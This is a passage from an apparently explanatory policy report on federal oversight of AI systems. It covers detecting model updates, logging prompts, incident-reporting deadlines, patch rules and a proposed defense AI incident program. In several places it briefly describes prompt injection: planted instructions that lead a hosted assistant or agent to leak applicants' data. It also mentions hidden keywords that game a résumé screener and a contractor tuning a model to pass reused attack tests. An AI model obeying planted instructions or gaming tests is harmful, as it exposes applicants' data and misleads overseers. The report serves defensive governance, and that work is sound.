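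| A vendor replaces a hosted model | The vendor announces it, or the outputs change | All tests of the model need repeating |

The last change is the hardest to detect, because the service may keep the same name and the agency can't compute a hash of weights it doesn't hold. If the contractor hosted the screener, the agency could send it the same 100 invented résumés every morning. The screener always gives the same résumé the same score, so any difference would mean that the model or the software around it had changed. A language model's answers vary even without an update, so the agency would have to compare rates. If the summary tool followed a planted instruction in 5 of 500 attempts one month and 25 of 500 the next, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. A contract that requires notice of updates is still better, since daily checks find an update only after people have begun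 to rely on it.

The department's guide doesn't apply retroactively to AI systems already running when it came out. Programs are supposed to apply it during their annual control reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade those systems. A Defense model that entered service in 2023 may therefore have no package of evidence to compare with its successor's.

### Continuous authorization

Under a continuous authorization to operate, which the Defense Department calls a cATO, an official in effect approves the way a team builds, tests and defends its software instead of approving each release. The team must show, among other things, that it monitors the system continuously and can actively defend it against attacks. This suits ordinary software that changes every day, because automated tests can block a faulty release. The department's 2025 guide left its chief information officer and its chief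 digital and AI officer to work out the criteria for AI systems.

The screener's criteria would need an automated attack test with a pass limit, but frequent releases give weak models more chances to pass. Under the sample contract's limit of 2 percent on 500 doctored résumés, a model with a true attack success rate of 3 percent passes by luck about one time in nine. If the contractor delivered an equally weak model every month and the agency tested each on new résumés, the chance that at least one would pass within a year is 1 − (8/9)^12, or about 76 percent. Reusing the same 500 résumés would be worse, since the contractor could gradually tune the model to them. A stricter limit, a larger test and a cap on repeat attempts would all help, but they would slow releases.

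### Logs, prompts and outputs

On May 22, 2026, OMB rescinded the logging requirements it had issued in 2021 after Russian hackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds software. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* reported that the 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, called for priority logs to be kept in active storage for 12 months and in cold storage for 18 more. FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* reported that more than a dozen agencies had failed to meet the memorandum's most basic requirements as of August 2023.

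The replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 2026), requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, allowing time to restore them from an archive. The logs must show which identity performed an operation, which data someone opened, changed or destroyed, and when an account gained new privileges. After an attack, they must help the agency work out how much data it affected and how the attacker got in.

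M-26-14 doesn't mention prompts or model outputs, although an agency needs a record of the model's input to trace a hijacking. The memorandum directed CISA to write a logging reference architecture and requires agencies to follow it. CISA released the architecture in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Under the architecture, agencies should log user prompts, system prompts (the operator's instructions), model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a summary by the technology vendor Swish Data. Civilian agencies should therefore plan to keep these records, although the instruction comes from CISA's document, not OMB's list of minimum requirements.

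Agencies' logging plans were due within 90 days of the architecture's release, by the end of November. Agencies have 320 days from the release, until about the middle of 2027, to reach the "Advanced" level of OMB's scale. An agency can reach that level with only three months of searchable logs, although Swish Data notes that it must still meet the six-month minimum.

A prompt log for the summary tool would contain the full text of every résumé, duplicating the applicants' personal information. OMB told CISA to include advice on protecting sensitive log data and on not recording data unlawfully. One way to do both is to log a document number and a hash of each résumé, and keep the résumé in the applicant database. Investigators could then reconstruct the model's input, as long as nobody had deleted the original résumé.

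The one-year minimum is also short for comparing hiring rounds. If the agency hires every March, it may delete the logs of one round just as the next begins. Separate federal records rules can require it to keep some logs longer. M-26-14 exempts national security systems and Defense systems whose compromise would seriously damage the department's mission. The Navy's screener is probably neither, so M-26-14 would cover it. The department's 2025 guide still cites the 2021 memorandum.

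### Who must be told about an incident

Federal law defines an incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. Under CISA's long-standing guidelines, a civilian agency reports a compromise to CISA within an hour after its security staff identify it. FISMA gives the agency seven days to notify Congress once it has a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident is major. OMB's memorandum requires an agency that knows or suspects that an intruder has compromised a federal network to give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

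In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed new procedures for cloud providers to report likely or confirmed incidents that threaten the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Leveling Up* (2026). A provider would rate the expected harm from N1 (negligible) to N5 (catastrophic for several agencies), then notify FedRAMP and each affected agency. It would also notify CISA under CISA's own instructions. The deadline would depend on the rating and the class of the service.

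| Class of service | Shortest deadline | Longest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A (pilot) and B (low) | 6 hours | One business day |
| C (moderate) | 1 hour | One business day |
| D (high) | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

FedRAMP planned to put the outcome into the Consolidated Rules it released in June, so the final figures may differ. If a planted instruction made a hosted assistant leak applicants' addresses at one agency, the provider might rate the leak N3, meaning a serious effect on one customer. If the same instruction worked at 20 agencies, the leak would be rated N4. An instruction that only made the assistant write a flattering summary might not count, since it leaves the agency's data untouched.

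If a provider replaces the model and every summary gets worse, that isn't an incident under these rules, because no one has broken in and no data has leaked. Drift in the screener isn't an incident either. M-25-21 requires the agency to monitor for both if the use is high-impact, but it sets no deadline for telling anyone outside the agency.

### Why patch deadlines don't suit learned weaknesses

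President Trump's Executive Order 14306, from June 2025, told the Defense and Homeland Security secretaries and the director of national intelligence to bring AI flaws into their agencies' existing processes for managing vulnerabilities by November 1, 2025. They were to track and report incidents and share "indicators of compromise", the traces that attackers leave. The agencies do not appear to have published what they changed. Defenders can share a malicious file's hash or an attacker's network address and block it everywhere, but this works less well against instructions planted for an AI system to read, because an attacker can reword them in a minute.

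Existing vulnerability management depends on the CVE list, which lets product owners check whether they are exposed. This works for the libraries around a model and sometimes for a product that contains one. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract private data by planting a message. Microsoft could close that route by changing the product.

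The screener's tendency to overrate certain words is a worse fit. It's hard to say whether overrating "leadership" and overrating "budget" are two flaws or one. The next retraining may remove either or replace it with another, and no version is known to be free of the problem. A number also wouldn't help anyone else, because only one agency uses the model.

CISA's current patching rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, was issued on June 10, 2026, and replaced two older directives. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that sells tools for complying with it, agencies must weigh four factors: whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. For the worst combination of these factors, agencies have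 as little as three calendar days to fix the flaw and must also check for signs of intrusion. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA tied the change partly to AI, which helps people find more flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them.

The screener does badly on two of the factors because it reads text from the public and anyone can automate adding keywords. But the KEV catalogue takes only flaws with CVE numbers, so a learned weakness can't be listed, however many applicants exploit it, and no deadline starts. If one did, the contractor would have three days to retrain the model and test it again, which would encourage careless work. The agency could, however, return to reading applications by hand in that time. For learned weaknesses, a short deadline to contain the harm would make more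 sense than a deadline to fix the model, with a new attack test before the screener goes back into use.

### The proposed defense reporting program

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as published in May 2026, would create one program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. Its definitions don't require a vulnerability to have a CVE number or an incident to involve an intruder.

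| Event at a Navy résumé screener or agent | Incident under current law | Reportable under the House text |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent e-mails applicants' addresses | Yes | Yes, as a security harm |
| Hidden keywords win interviews | Debatable | Yes, at least as a vulnerability |
| New weights make the ranking much worse | Probably not | Yes, if performance falls materially |
| Tests show that the agent would have leaked data | Not by itself | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
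| Someone steals the weights | Yes | The weakness that allowed it, yes |

The department would have to name an official to collect the reports and decide whether each one needs a response across the department, within a program or locally. For department-wide and program-level problems, the official would coordinate fixes, new tests or limits on use. For a department-wide problem, the program would also need a written plan and would have to confirm that any fixes in it were in place before continuing to use the system. The text doesn't require proof that the fixes work, which for a retrained model is harder to establish than whether they are in place.

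Service members, employees and contractors at any level could report in good faith without retaliation, an idea the committee drew from safety reporting and vulnerability disclosure programs. That matters because a personnel specialist may be the first to notice that the best-scored candidates are oddly weak, and have no scan result as evidence. Reports must be "prompt", but there is no deadline in hours. The program would cover only the Defense Department, so there would still be no equivalent for the civilian agency's screener.

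Section 1512 of the same bill, which is separate from section 1512 of the 2026 act, would require a registry that tracks the version history, performance and security status of models on the department's shared AI platforms. The registry would make unannounced updates easier to trace, though the section's main purpose is to put new AI systems on those platforms within 30 days of their public release.

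The House passed its bill, which included the reporting program, on July 22, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. By mid-November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a larger bill that might include the defense act and said the text could come out that weekend, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). As of December 5, the program was not law, and it was unknown whether the compromise would include it. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, the bills will expire and Democratic committee leaders will start again.

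### Disposal

When an agency retires an ordinary system, it wipes the disks and closes the accounts. For an AI system, the Department of Defense also wants programs to dispose of the training data, the weights, the test results and the containers (the software packages that run the model). Disposing of the weights matters because an attacker may be able to recover training résumés from them. Disposing of the test results matters because a report on the Navy's screener would effectively list phrases that work against it, and the next version may have the same weakness.

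The department disposes of cloud data by destroying the encryption keys, which makes the files unreadable. This works if no one kept an unencrypted copy. A contractor that trained the screener on its own computers may still have the résumés, several earlier sets of weights and a newer model trained from those weights, so the contract should cover these too. An agency can't dispose of a commercial model that other customers still use, but it can delete its own instructions, logs and uploaded files after checking which ones it must keep as federal records.
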